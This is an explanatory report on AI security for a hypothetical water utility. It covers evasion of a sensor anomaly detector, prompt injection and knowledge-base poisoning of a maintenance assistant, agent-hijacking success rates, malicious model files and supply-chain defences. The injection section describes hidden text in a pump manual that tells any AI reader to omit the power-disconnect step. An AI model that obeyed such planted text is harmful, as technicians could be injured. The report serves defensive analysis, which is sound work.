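Replay works best when the attacker controls every sensor, because genuine old readings agree with one another. If the attacker replays only some sensors, the old readings may conflict with current ones from the rest. On the simulated network, replaying a hand-picked set of sensors often raised more alarms than no concealment, until the attacker controlled 40 of the 43. The researchers conclude that replay fails when the attacker controls less than about 95% of the sensors. Their results do not support this as a general rule, since replaying the sensors of a single PLC on the same network cut the detector's recall from 0.60 to 0.36.

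The white-box result on WADI is more worrying for a utility with scattered pump stations. The attacker reduced recall from 0.68 to 0.12 by altering four of the 82 sensors. The black-box attacker, who controlled all the sensors but had only 16 hours of normal WADI data to learn from, reduced recall to 0.24.

The researchers also ran the detector live on the testbed and repeated five of the attacks. It caught four of them when they were not concealed and none when they were. The researchers simulated the changes to the readings and let the attacker alter every sensor, so the trial does not show that an attacker with limited access would succeed in a working plant. It does show that the concealment methods are fast enough to use in one.

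Recall in these experiments is the share of moments during attacks that a detector flags, rather than the share of attacks it catches. A detector that flags 12% of the moments in a long attack may still alert an operator once, which could be enough. However, these detectors missed about a third or more of the moments even before anyone tried to deceive them. They are also research models from 2019 or earlier, so the utility cannot use these figures to predict how a product sold in 2026 would perform.

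### Defences for sensor models

NIST considers three defences against evasion the most promising. Adversarial training adds manipulated examples with their correct labels to the training data. Randomised smoothing runs the model on many slightly noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check whether small changes can alter the output. The first two usually make the model less accurate, and the third requires a lot of computation.

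Adversarial training is also a poor fit for A. Erba and colleagues point out that a reconstruction-based detector learns only from normal operation, so it has no attack examples to which manipulated ones could be added.

A vendor's claim that its model resists evasion deserves some scepticism. NIST describes one study in which researchers bypassed 10 methods for detecting adversarial examples, and another in which attacks designed for each defence defeated all 13 that were tested. A defence tested only against older attacks may fail against one designed for it.

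The utility may get more protection from checks outside the model. One option is a water-balance rule that compares a tank's change in level with the metered flows in and out. Another is a second level gauge whose readings reach the control room without passing through the station's PLC.

Adding the second gauge to A's inputs may not be enough. NIST notes that redundant information does not by itself make a model robust, although its evidence comes from models that combine different kinds of data, such as images and text. In the example above, suppose a tank's two gauges disagree by half a metre, which is an error of 0.1 on A's scale. Because this error affects only one of about 50 sensors, it adds just 0.0002 to E, too little to raise an alarm. A separate rule that allows the gauges to differ by at most 0.2 metres would raise an alarm immediately.

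Such rules require few resources and are easy to explain to an operator, but they cannot replace A because each rule catches only the contradiction that somebody anticipated.

### How a manual can instruct component C

C, the maintenance assistant, uses retrieval-augmented generation. When a technician asks about a sticking valve, a search program finds relevant passages in the utility's documents. The language model then receives the provider's instructions, the question and the passages as one long text. Nothing in this text reliably separates the instructions the model should follow from the material it should only read.

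Suppose an attacker breaks into a supplier's website and adds an instruction to a pump manual, in white letters on a white background, for any AI system that reads it to leave out the step of disconnecting the power. A person would not see the instruction on the page, but the program that extracts the text for C would copy it along with the rest. A technician who then asks how to open the pump gets a fluent answer that omits disconnecting the power.

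Attackers can also use the maintenance log. Anybody who can write in it, including an outside contractor or somebody with a stolen password, can leave a note that C may retrieve months later. NIST describes research in which a single crafted document in such a collection manipulated the answers. Researchers call this knowledge base poisoning, but it involves no training, and deleting the document removes the attack.

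An injected instruction can also expose data. Researchers have made assistants send private information to an attacker by putting it in a web address and then contacting that address. The utility has uploaded plant documents to C, so it should ask the provider whether C can open links or load images from external sites. NIST also describes injections that spread by making the assistant copy them into new messages. If C drafted work orders and the utility saved them in the log, C could later retrieve an injected instruction that it had copied into them.

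Providers can train models to give their own instructions priority over text from documents, mark untrusted passages, or filter out anything that looks like a command. NIST warns that these measures do not stop every technique. It suggests that designers plan for injection to succeed sometimes, for example by using several models with different permissions. For C, the utility could remove hidden text before it uploads a document, restrict who can add documents, and have technicians check safety steps in the original manual. Checking the manual helps only if the technician looks at the visible page and the attacker has not changed that page too.

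### Measured success rates

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests how easily attackers can take over AI agents by this method, which it calls agent hijacking. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 and updated that December, describes tests of agents that used an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in simulated settings such as an office and a bank. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks specifically for this model, and the best of them succeeded in 81% of cases, on tasks they had not used to develop it. The low success rate of existing attacks was therefore a poor guide to how the model would do against a determined attacker.

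*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a later and much larger test, a public competition run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. In 41 scenarios, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, the attack had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. In one scenario, an email assistant marked a message about an urgent deadline as read and omitted it from its summary.

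Dziemian and colleagues treat these percentages as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants knew the conversation and the exact action they had to cause, which real attackers seldom would. But in most scenarios, an attack that caused the harm still counted as a failure if it left a visible trace. The rates also include every trial attempt, while participants submitted only 67,634 attempts for judging, about 13% of which succeeded.

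The number of attempts also matters, because an injected manual can affect the model again each time a technician's question retrieves it. CAISI repeated five of its attacks 25 times each. Gray Swan measured repeated attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. VentureBeat reported figures that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

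| Model and setting | Success on one attempt | Success after repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five CAISI tasks | 57% | 80% after 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10; 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200; 57.1% with added safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6, restricted coding task | 0% | 0% after 200 |

If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 99% of the time. The measured figure was 63%, which suggests that some attacks almost never work while others soon succeed. The two rows for Opus 4.6 show that the setting can matter more than the model or the number of attempts. In the competition, 0.5% of attempts on Opus 4.5 succeeded, compared with 4.7% of the strong attacks, so a single percentage means little without a description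 of the attacks.

Developers have since released newer models, such as Claude Fable 5.1, whose *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) is dated September. A model of that generation may resist many of the attacks in the table, but the utility should not infer this from the model's general ability, because Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between capability and robustness. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that attacks developed against robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones. This matters for C because its provider might switch to a cheaper model.

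Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The utility could ask C's provider for recent results on the model C uses, including the number of attempts and the safeguards in place. None of these tests involved a maintenance assistant at a water plant. C can currently only mislead people, but an assistant that could issue work orders would be more like the agents tested. In a request for information reported by MeriTalk, CAISI warned that hijacked agents could affect real-world systems and public safety.

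### An intruder who already controls the PLC

Suppose an intruder logs in to the PLC at a pump station with a default password, stops the pump, and makes the PLC send normal readings to the control room. The AI monitoring the station receives the false readings and raises no alarm. It is not obvious whether this is an attack on the PLC or on the AI.

NIST limits its taxonomy to attacks that exploit how models learn from data, and leaves attacks on the platforms that run them to ordinary cybersecurity. The break-in clearly belongs in the second group. But the intruder also controls A's input, which is the access that evasion requires. If they chose the readings to keep A silent, the attack is evasion too. If they only wanted to deceive the operators and did not know A existed, the attack does not strictly fit a definition based on the attacker's goal, although A fails in the same way.

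The operators will rarely know what the intruder intended. They can still use both answers, because each one leads to different safeguards.

| Target | Safeguards | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The PLC | Replace the default password, take the PLC off the internet, compare its program with a trusted copy | An intruder who gets in another way can still hide from A |
| The AI | Add a gauge that bypasses the PLC, check the water balance, test A with falsified readings | The intruder can still stop the pump |

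Erba and colleagues expect that fully authenticated sensor signals would eventually prevent the kind of concealment they studied, though with some disruption to normal operation. If the PLC adds the digital signatures, an intruder inside it can sign false readings. The sensor itself therefore has to sign them, and many old sensors cannot.

Treating the incident only as a PLC problem would also cause mistakes afterwards. A's model needs no repair, but the false readings could poison its next training set, so the utility must keep them out. Investigators also should not use A's alarm history to date the intrusion, since the intruder may have controlled A's inputs for weeks.

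### Whether a robust detector matters after a breach

Some engineers would spend nothing on making A more resistant to manipulated inputs. An intruder who controls the PLC can stop the pump whether or not A detects it, and one who reaches A's server can switch A off. Most intruders may not need sophisticated methods. NIST cites a study of a commercial detector of phishing websites in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using the optimisation methods common in research. A utility with default passwords on its PLCs would do better to change them before buying a specially hardened model.

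A is a security tool that is supposed to reveal intruders who get past passwords and firewalls. A detector that works only when no intruder is in the network can still find leaks, but it offers no protection against one and may give the operators false confidence.

How convincing manipulated inputs are depends on how much the intruder controls. If they can alter every reading that reaches the control room, a more robust model will hardly help. Replay alone reduced the detector's recall to zero on the simulated network, because the detector received only genuine readings from another day. The remaining defence is information from outside the network, such as a technician's gauge reading or a customer's report of low pressure.

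If an intruder has broken into only one of the utility's dozen stations, A still receives genuine readings from the other stations and the treatment plant. A good detector could use these to detect that the falsified readings contradict them. An ordinary one may not, since altering four sensors was enough to hide most of the attack in the WADI results. Spending on robustness could help here, once the utility has fixed its passwords and installed a few independent gauges. The utility could ask A's vendor to falsify one station's readings at a time in recordings of past incidents and report how many incidents A still detects.

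## The model supply chain

The model supply chain consists of everyone who contributes data, models, software, equipment or services to an AI product, before or after a customer buys it. The water utility bought component A, its anomaly detector, from one company and rents component C, its maintenance assistant, from another. Both companies depend on suppliers the utility has never dealt with. A harmful change by any of them can reach the utility through an ordinary purchase or update, without a break-in at the plant.

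### Eight stages and what could change at each

The table traces a plausible supply chain for each component.

| Stage | Component A | Component C | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Sensor recordings from the vendor's earlier customers | Web pages, books and other text | Somebody falsifies recordings or publishes poisoned pages |
| Labelled data | Staff notes on which recordings show normal operation | Example answers and ratings from contractors | Somebody labels a leak as normal or rewards unsafe advice |
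| Base model | None, or a general forecasting model from another company | A large language model from the provider or another developer | The model contains a backdoor |
| Fine-tuning | Adjustment to this utility's plant | Further training to follow instructions | A few poisoned examples change the model's behaviour |
| Software libraries | Programs that load the model and prepare readings | Programs that run the model and search documents | Malicious code steals passwords or alters inputs |
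| Chips | The processor in the control-room server | Specialised processors in a data centre | A chip has tampered firmware or calculates wrongly |
| Hosting | The utility's own server, which the vendor set up | Cloud servers shared with other customers | An administrator or another customer gains access to the model or data |
| Updates | New model files every few months | A new model whenever the provider chooses | An intruder replaces a file, or the supplier introduces a fault |

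Some of these changes can happen without an attacker. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), the July 2026 draft of NIST's SP 800-239, describes silent data corruption, in which a processor gives a wrong result without reporting an error. According to the draft, many defective chips pass the manufacturers' tests. Such a chip could damage a model during training or make a sound model give a bad answer.

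The supply chain continues after installation, since Megas and colleagues include the data a working model receives as well as its training data. By this definition, the company that makes the tank gauges is one of A's suppliers, and the writer of a pump manual is one of C's.

### Attacks on model files, names and packages

Developers often save models in a format called pickle, which stores instructions for rebuilding the model. The Python programming language follows these instructions when it loads the file, so a malicious pickle file can run an attacker's commands before the model makes any predictions.

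In February 2025, Karlo Zanki of the security company ReversingLabs reported two such models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. Their hidden code connected the victim's computer to an attacker's server. The site's scanner had missed it, partly because the files used an unusual kind of compression. Hugging Face removed both models within a day of the report. Guo and Tomlinson cite Zanki's report for their claim that incidents involving malicious models have increased significantly. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, though, and Zanki thought they looked like a test of the method.

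Attackers can also exploit a model's name. In September 2025, researchers at Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 showed that when a developer deleted a Hugging Face account, somebody else could sometimes register the same name and upload a different model at the old address. Any program that downloaded the model by name would then fetch the replacement. In a demonstration, the researchers used this method to run their own code on Google's and Microsoft's cloud AI services.

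The third case involved ordinary software. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python package that connects programs to language models. The code collected passwords and access keys from computers that installed it. The Python Package Index, which distributes LiteLLM, blocked both versions within hours. C's provider could plausibly use a package like this, and the utility would have no way of knowing.

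In all three cases the danger came from code that ran on the victim's computer, not from a model trained to give subtly wrong answers. Familiar precautions, such as installing only approved versions and opening unfamiliar files on an isolated machine, would therefore have helped. However, publicly known cases may be unrepresentative, because stolen passwords are easier to notice than a detector that ignores one kind of leak.

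A simple defence against malicious model files is to use a format that stores only a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and cannot run commands. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, guidance from security agencies in eight countries, recommends such formats. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) first published the guidance on October 16, 2025, and the NSA released it in March 2026, according to CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities*. The agencies see few significant drawbacks to these formats, so A's vendor would need a good reason not to use one.

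### AI inside ordinary equipment

Operators can check a model's supply chain only if they know the model exists. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, joint guidance dated December 3, 2025, notes that some modern PLCs run small pre-trained models, for example to detect anomalies or balance loads. A utility that replaces a worn-out controller could therefore acquire an AI model without intending to.

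A utility's purchase order for a controller may not mention that the product contains a learned model, especially if the manufacturer bought the model from another company. CISA and its partners point out that engineers in critical infrastructure have used machine learning and statistical modelling for many years. A salesperson who thinks of a learned model as "analytics" or "adaptive control" could honestly say that the product contains no AI. The utility will get a more useful answer if it asks whether any part of the product uses a model trained on data.

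A software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, can also help show whether a product contains a model. If the SBOM for a new controller includes a machine-learning library, the controller probably runs a model. But the model itself may not be listed. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), from CISA and its partners, allows an SBOM to leave out files that are not code, and a vendor could argue that a file of weights is not code.

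### What NIST asks of buyers and suppliers

Ten outcomes in the Cybersecurity Framework, GV.SC-01 to GV.SC-10, concern suppliers. The table summarises how Megas and colleagues apply them to AI in the December 2025 preliminary draft of the Cyber AI Profile. It lists two priorities for each outcome, one for securing AI systems and one for using AI in cyber defence, where 1 is the highest.

| Row | Outcome | Secure | Defend | Advice specific to AI |
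|---|---|---|---|---|
| GV.SC-01 | A programme for managing supplier risk | 2 | 2 | Understand the origins of all AI components, including data |
| GV.SC-02 | Agreed roles for suppliers and customers | 3 | 3 | Use an AI bill of materials |
| GV.SC-03 | Supplier risk as part of wider risk management | 1 | 2 | Treat data as seriously as software |
| GV.SC-04 | A ranking of suppliers by importance | 2 | 3 | Rank defensive models by the harm they could cause if compromised |
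| GV.SC-05 | Security requirements in contracts | 2 | 2 | Require vendors to disclose the scope of the model and data, and their support in an incident |
| GV.SC-06 | Checks before signing a contract | 2 | 3 | Examine the supplier's data and its training and evaluation methods |
| GV.SC-07 | Monitoring of supplier risk during the contract | 1 | 1 | Monitor supplied models, datasets and interfaces for signs of compromise |
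| GV.SC-08 | Suppliers' part in incident planning | 2 | 3 | Include suppliers of models and data |
| GV.SC-09 | Monitoring of supply-chain security throughout a product's life | 3 | 3 | None |
| GV.SC-10 | Plans for the end of a contract | 3 | 3 | Check who owns the data and how the supplier may use them |

In the first row, Megas and colleagues write that data provenance should be "weighted just as heavily as software and hardware origin". This makes sense for a product like A, which learned what a leak looks like from the vendor's recordings. The utility's billing program, by contrast, calculates bills the same way wherever the customer records came from. If the utility knew only who made A's server and wrote its code, it would know little about which leaks A can detect.

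The priorities do not fully reflect this view. An AI bill of materials, the most obvious way to record where data came from, has only priority 3. The advice that vendors should disclose the scope of their models and data appears only under Defend, but the utility should also apply it to C's provider. The utility should rank the contractor that supplies component B, the demand forecaster, above C's much larger provider, because B's schedules reach the pumps without human approval.

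SP 800-161 Revision 1, final since May 2022 and updated in November 2024, is NIST's general guide to supplier risk. It divides the work among three levels. At the utility, the general manager would set the policy, the head of operations would decide which suppliers matter most, and the computer specialist would check each product. NIST also wants buyers to have their suppliers pass security requirements on to subcontractors. This matters for A because its vendor may have bought the base model. Some federal procurements require SP 800-161, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, an alert by the law firm Wiley, but a town's purchase of A from a private vendor is not a federal procurement.

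SP 800-218A, final since July 2024, is for companies that build models. It extends NIST's practices for secure software development to generative AI and very large general-purpose models. It recommends that developers check data for signs of poisoning and tampering before training, and record which data have no known origin. The guidance covers C's provider but probably not A's vendor, since A is a small predictive model, though the same two practices would suit that vendor.

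The draft SP 800-239, by Guo and Tomlinson, covers the data centres where companies train and run large models. NIST accepted comments on it until September 25, 2026. The draft recommends that operators keep chain-of-custody records that trace data from its arrival to its effect on a model's weights. It also recommends that a person approve each model before it enters service, because weak controls can accidentally let through an incorrect or unapproved version. It describes threats to the supply of chips, software and models, but leaves the data centre's own supply chain to a separate project.

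Much of this is ordinary supplier management, extended to cover data. The Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) similarly concluded that existing NIST and international practices, such as access controls, monitoring and encryption, could reduce many of the risks to AI data, but that some risks do not fit those practices well.

### Questions for the vendor

The utility's computer specialist cannot work through all these documents before every purchase. Seven questions cover the main points.

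| Question | Related guidance |
|---|---|
| Which parts of the product use a model trained on data, and who supplied each part? | GV.SC-01 |
| Where did the training data come from, who labelled them, who could change them, and how did you check them? | GV.SC-06, SP 800-218A |
| How do you test a new model, and who approves its release? | GV.SC-06, SP 800-239 |
| Will every update include signed files and a new AI bill of materials? | GV.SC-02 |
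| Which of these requirements do you impose on your own suppliers? | SP 800-161 |
| How quickly will you tell us about an incident or a change of supplier, and how will you help us? | GV.SC-05, GV.SC-08 |
| May you train on our data, and what happens to them when the contract ends? | GV.SC-10 |

The vendor's answers should become part of the contract. If the vendor says in a sales meeting that it tests every model on recorded leaks, the utility can ask for the results with each update.

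### Integrity, provenance and trustworthiness

Suppliers often describe a signed model as "trusted", which can blur the differences between its integrity, provenance and trustworthiness. A model file has integrity if nobody has changed it without authorisation since a particular point, such as its release. Its provenance is the record of where the model and its data came from and who changed them. The model's trustworthiness depends on whether it is fit for its purpose, which includes being accurate, safe and secure enough.

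For example, an unbroken seal on a sample bottle from the utility's laboratory is evidence of integrity, and a label naming the well and the person who took the sample is evidence of provenance. Somebody still has to test the water to determine whether it is safe to drink.

### How hashing and signing work

Hashes can reveal changes to a model file. SHA-256, a hash function standardised by NIST, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

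A vendor can publish the hash of each new model file, and a computer specialist can compare it with the hash of the downloaded copy. But an intruder who controls the vendor's website can replace both the file and the published hash, so the hashes will still match.

A digital signature prevents this by using a pair of mathematically related keys. The vendor keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to its customers. The procedure has six steps:

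1. The vendor lists every file in the update with its hash, then calculates a hash of the list, h.
2. It uses its private key to calculate a signature, s, from h.
3. It sends the utility the files, the list and s.
4. The utility's computer hashes each file and compares the results with the list.
5. It hashes the list and uses the public key to check that s matches this hash.
6. It installs the update only if both checks succeed.

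RSA is a widely used signature method. In an example with very small numbers, the public key consists of 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the hash h is 4. In the formulas, "mod 33" means the remainder after division by 33.

s = 4⁷ mod 33 = 16

16³ mod 33 = 4

The vendor does the first calculation and the utility does the second. The utility gets 4, which matches the hash of the list, so it accepts the update. If an intruder had changed the list so that its hash was 5, the signature would still give 4, and the utility would reject the update. The intruder would need the private key to calculate a signature for 5. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, because anyone can work out the private key from numbers as small as these.

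The utility must get the public key through a separate channel, such as the signed contract, because an intruder on the download site could replace the key too. The signed list should cover the whole update. If the vendor signs only the model's weights, someone could raise A's alarm threshold in an unsigned settings file. NCSC-NZ and its partners also warn that attackers can hide code in installation scripts and in the programs that prepare a model's inputs.

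### A correctly signed model with poisoned data

Suppose somebody at A's vendor relabels recordings of slow leaks as normal operation. The vendor doesn't notice, trains a new version of A on them, and signs the update with its genuine key. The utility installs the update because every hash matches and the signature is valid, and the new version then fails to flag slow leaks.

The file has integrity because it is exactly what the vendor released. Its provenance is only partly known, because the signature shows that the vendor released it but the utility has no record of the relabelling. A is not trustworthy as a leak detector, even though signing worked as intended. Hashes and signatures cannot reveal changes made before publication, a limitation that NCSC-NZ and its partners warn about for datasets.

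The vendor could extend the record back to the labels by keeping a signed log of every change to them. An investigator could then find which account relabeled the slow leaks as "normal" and on what day. The log would not stop the vendor from training on the bad labels unless somebody reviewed the changes before training.

Rebuilding the model would not help either. NCSC-NZ and its partners recommend reproducible builds, in which a developer releases a product's components and instructions so that others can build it and compare hashes. The comparison could reveal that an intruder had swapped the finished file, but anyone who rebuilt A from the relabelled recordings would get the same faulty detector.

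The utility is more likely to find the fault by testing the exact file it plans to install on recordings of its own past leaks, provided that some of them were slow. It should keep the file's hash with the results. Once the vendor discovers the relabelling, it can announce which releases it trained on the bad labels, and each customer can use the signature to check whether it installed one of them.

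### What an AI bill of materials records

An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets to the usual list of software components. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a set of minimum elements for one in May 2026, building on the outline in BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The set has 50 elements in seven clusters.

| Cluster | Possible entries for component A |
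|---|---|
| Metadata | Who wrote the list, when, and with which tool; the author's signature |
| System | A's version, the source of its readings and the destination of its alarms |
| Models | The model's developer, version, hash, known limitations and any earlier model it came from |
| Datasets | Where the recordings came from, how somebody labelled them, and a hash of the dataset |
| Infrastructure | Libraries and firmware, with a link to a list of hardware |
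| Security | Safeguards, certifications and a link to known vulnerabilities |
| Performance indicators | Results of robustness tests and the share of time that A is available |

The two common formats for software lists are SPDX and CycloneDX, which both people and machines can read. CycloneDX also has a version for machine learning. If a researcher finds a dangerous flaw in a library, the utility can search its lists for that library in minutes instead of calling every vendor. It could search for a poisoned dataset the same way if the lists included dataset hashes. WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Release Joint Guidance*, a notice from the water sector's information-sharing organisation, adds that these lists can help utilities understand how an AI tool uses their data and which outside services it depends on.

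None of this official guidance obliges an American water utility to obtain such a list. The G7 elements are voluntary, unlike the parallel obligations in the EU's AI Act (Morgan Lewis, *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements*, 2026). The SBOM guidance that CISA and its partners published on July 29, 2026 applies to all software, including AI, but creates no new requirements and adds no elements specific to AI. The eight-country guidance of October 2025 does advise organisations to require and maintain an AI bill of materials or equivalent documentation. A vendor that also sells in Europe may need to prepare an ordinary SBOM anyway, because the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires one from manufacturers of digital products.

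### What a list cannot reveal

A list can be accurate even if the model it describes is bad. In the example of the relabelled leaks, the vendor could correctly record the dataset's name, source and hash, and the list would still contain no sign of a problem.

A list may also be incomplete. The author's signature shows that nobody has changed the list since it was signed, but not that it includes everything. CISA and its partners suggest that buyers could check for unlisted components with tools that examine the finished software. They also want authors to state whether they do not know the missing information or are deliberately withholding it. The utility could negotiate over withheld information. But if A's vendor does not know who labelled its recordings, the utility has learned something important about the vendor, and no contract term will recover the answer.

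C's provider may have to enter the hash as "unknown" if it rents the language model from another developer and cannot access the model file. Cloud software also changes so often that a new list for every version could overwhelm both the supplier and the customer, as CISA and its partners acknowledge. For C, a notice before each model change would probably be more useful than a new list every day.

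The G7 group considered adding a separate element for an AI system's level of autonomy but decided against it, partly because countries may deal with autonomy through safety rules. This leaves out one of the most important differences between A and B, which is that only B can change how a pump runs. Their lists of sensor data, libraries and model files could look similar. A careful reader might infer the difference from the description of data flows, but the utility should record it explicitly.

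The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considers a list insufficient on its own and recommends connecting it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. A list that the computer specialist saves but never searches would do little for the utility's security.

### Suppliers that refuse to disclose training data

Megas and colleagues want buyers to ensure that a supplier's training methods and input data are "accessible and transparent". Many suppliers will refuse, sometimes for good reasons. A's vendor probably collected its recordings from other water utilities, whose contracts may forbid sharing. The recordings could also help an attacker. CISA and its partners warn that large collections of operational data can help attackers plan more targeted damage to a plant. C's provider may want to protect its data from competitors or from copyright claims.

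Full disclosure of the training data would not help this utility much. One computer specialist could not inspect a language model's training text and would have trouble judging years of recordings from unfamiliar plants. Evidence of how the supplier handled the data would be more useful, and the supplier can often provide it without sharing the data.

A contract can require the vendor to describe the types and sources of data, give notice of important changes, and report incidents promptly. NCSC-NZ and its partners also suggest audit rights and limits on using the customer's data for training. An independent auditor could examine A's recordings under a confidentiality agreement and tell the utility only whether the vendor's description is accurate.

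As a technical compromise, the vendor can hash A's training data and give the utility only the resulting code, from which nobody could reconstruct the recordings. If A later misses a series of leaks, the vendor would have to produce data that match the code, and could not quietly substitute a cleaner dataset. However, the hash would not prove that the vendor had trained A on those data. To check this, an auditor might have to retrain the model and compare its behaviour.

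A town of 50,000 people may not have enough bargaining power to get any of this. It could buy jointly with neighbouring utilities, or ask for documents that the vendor already prepares for larger customers. C's provider is unlikely to change its standard terms for one town. If a supplier refuses, the utility can choose another product or limit the harm this one could do, for example by keeping simple fixed alarms alongside A and not letting C issue work orders.

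B is an easier case because the contractor trains it on water records that the utility owns. But the contractor first cleans those records by removing gaps and odd readings, and the utility would not see a mistake or malicious change made during cleaning. The contract should require the contractor to return the cleaned data each month, with the new model and a list of what it changed.

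## AI components inside operational technology

Connecting Component B, the water utility's demand forecaster, to a pump could be dangerous even if the contractor supplies it with a valid signature and untampered training data. Operational technology (OT) tolerates delays, restarts and repairs much less easily than an office network does. This restricts how a utility can protect its AI components and is a good reason to limit what those components can do.

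### Why ordinary IT remedies can cause outages

NIST's guide to OT security, SP 800-82 Revision 3, finalized in September 2023, compares OT with office systems. Stouffer and colleagues put human safety first and protection of the process second, and they reject any security measure that impairs safety. Many industrial processes run continuously, so operators have to plan outages days or weeks ahead. Some equipment must also respond within a fixed time, with little variation in timing. OT components commonly last 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office equipment, and some use operating systems that no longer receive updates. Old controllers may not have enough memory for encryption or error logs.

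Under these conditions, a remedy that an IT department uses every week can stop a pump.

| IT remedy | How it could cause an outage | A safer version for OT |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic updates | A controller restarts during the morning peak | Test the update on a spare controller and install it when the tank is full |
| Network scanning | Unexpected messages freeze an old controller | Listen to normal traffic without sending anything |
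| Dividing the network with firewalls | A new rule blocks readings that a controller needs | Record several weeks of traffic before blocking any of it |
| Encrypting all messages | A slow processor delays an urgent command | Sign the messages without encrypting them |
| Locking accounts after wrong passwords | An operator cannot stop a pump in an emergency | Keep a manual stop button at the station |

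SC Media's *How to build an OT security operating model* mentions two similar failures: a scanner that trips protective relays, which disconnect electrical equipment during a fault, and network segmentation that blocks control messages. It advises adjusting the tools, their settings or the order of installation, and treating early failures of this kind as normal.

Patching is the hardest remedy to replace. Help Net Security's *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (2026) reports that 42% of more than 1,600 security and operations leaders surveyed named old equipment they cannot patch as their biggest cybersecurity risk. Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, conducted the survey, but the result fits what NIST says about equipment lifetimes.

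AI makes the mismatch worse. B's contractor delivers a new model every month, so a controller that lasts 15 years could receive schedules from 180 versions of B. Stouffer and colleagues want both the vendor and the operator to test software changes thoroughly before installation. A utility can test a controller update by hand every few years, but it would need a largely automatic test for a model that changes every month.

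Response times also limit where AI is useful. A pump schedule can arrive a minute late without harm, but the rule that stops the pump when pipe pressure exceeds its limit may have to act within a fraction of a second. That rule therefore belongs in the programmable logic controller (PLC) rather than in a model the PLC reaches over a network.

### Attacks on the controllers around the AI

An August 2026 advisory warned operators about AI-generated scripts aimed at Siemens S7 controllers, a widely used family of PLCs. The IT Nerd reported that such scripts exploit familiar weaknesses. Like a script written by hand, an AI-generated script works only if it can reach the controller and the controller accepts its commands.

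Many controllers accept commands from anyone who can reach them, because their protocols often have no way to check who sent a message or whether somebody changed it on the way. Secure versions have existed since the early 2000s, but Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* (2026) describes CISA interviews in which operators explained why they rarely use them. Upgrading a component for secure communication can cost as much as the component did originally. Operators can stop forged commands by signing messages without encrypting them, but many assumed that they would have to encrypt all their traffic, which would make it harder to monitor and troubleshoot.

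For B, this means a PLC may be unable to tell a genuine schedule from a false one. If the PLC is too old to check signatures, the utility can put a small computer, called a gateway, in front of it to pass on only the schedules that B signed.

Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports the main results of a 2026 survey of operators about these threats by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation. In the survey, 44% of respondents named internet-reachable devices as a way into industrial networks, up from 33% a year earlier, and 39% had seen automated scanning and exploitation of such devices. A pump station is no longer safe just because nobody has heard of it, since an attacker can scan the whole internet with very little effort.

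In the SANS Institute survey announced in *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026), 58% of respondents reported malware that adapts to avoid detection in OT, yet only 18% were very confident that their tools could detect and respond to an AI-enabled attack. The 58% figure is hard to interpret because organisations that doubt their own detection cannot count such attacks reliably. The announcement also lists a speaker from OPSWAT, a company that sells OT security products.

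### The Purdue model and components A, B and C

Engineers often describe an industrial network with the Purdue model, which arranges the network's computers in levels from the physical equipment up to the business offices. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the Australian government's cyber agency, use the model in their December 2025 guidance on AI in OT to show where operators might put AI. The table applies the model to the utility.

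| Level | What it contains | Examples at the utility | AI component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and machinery | Tank gauges, pumps, valves | None, but A's readings start here |
| 1: local controllers | Computers that run one process | PLCs | None at present |
| 2: local supervision | Displays and alarms for operators | Control-room screens | A, the anomaly detector |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Stored readings and planning for the whole site | Meter database, scheduling server | B, the demand forecaster |
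| 4 and 5: business networks | Office systems | Billing computer, email | C, the maintenance assistant, which staff reach through the internet |

CISA and ASD's ACSC expect predictive models mostly at Levels 0 to 3 and language models at Levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data the operator has exported from the plant. The utility follows this pattern.

The utility needs to know what each component can change, as well as the level at which it runs. A sends alarms to people, while B, one level higher, sends schedules down to the PLCs. If the utility judged risk by level alone, it would treat B as more remote from the pumps than A.

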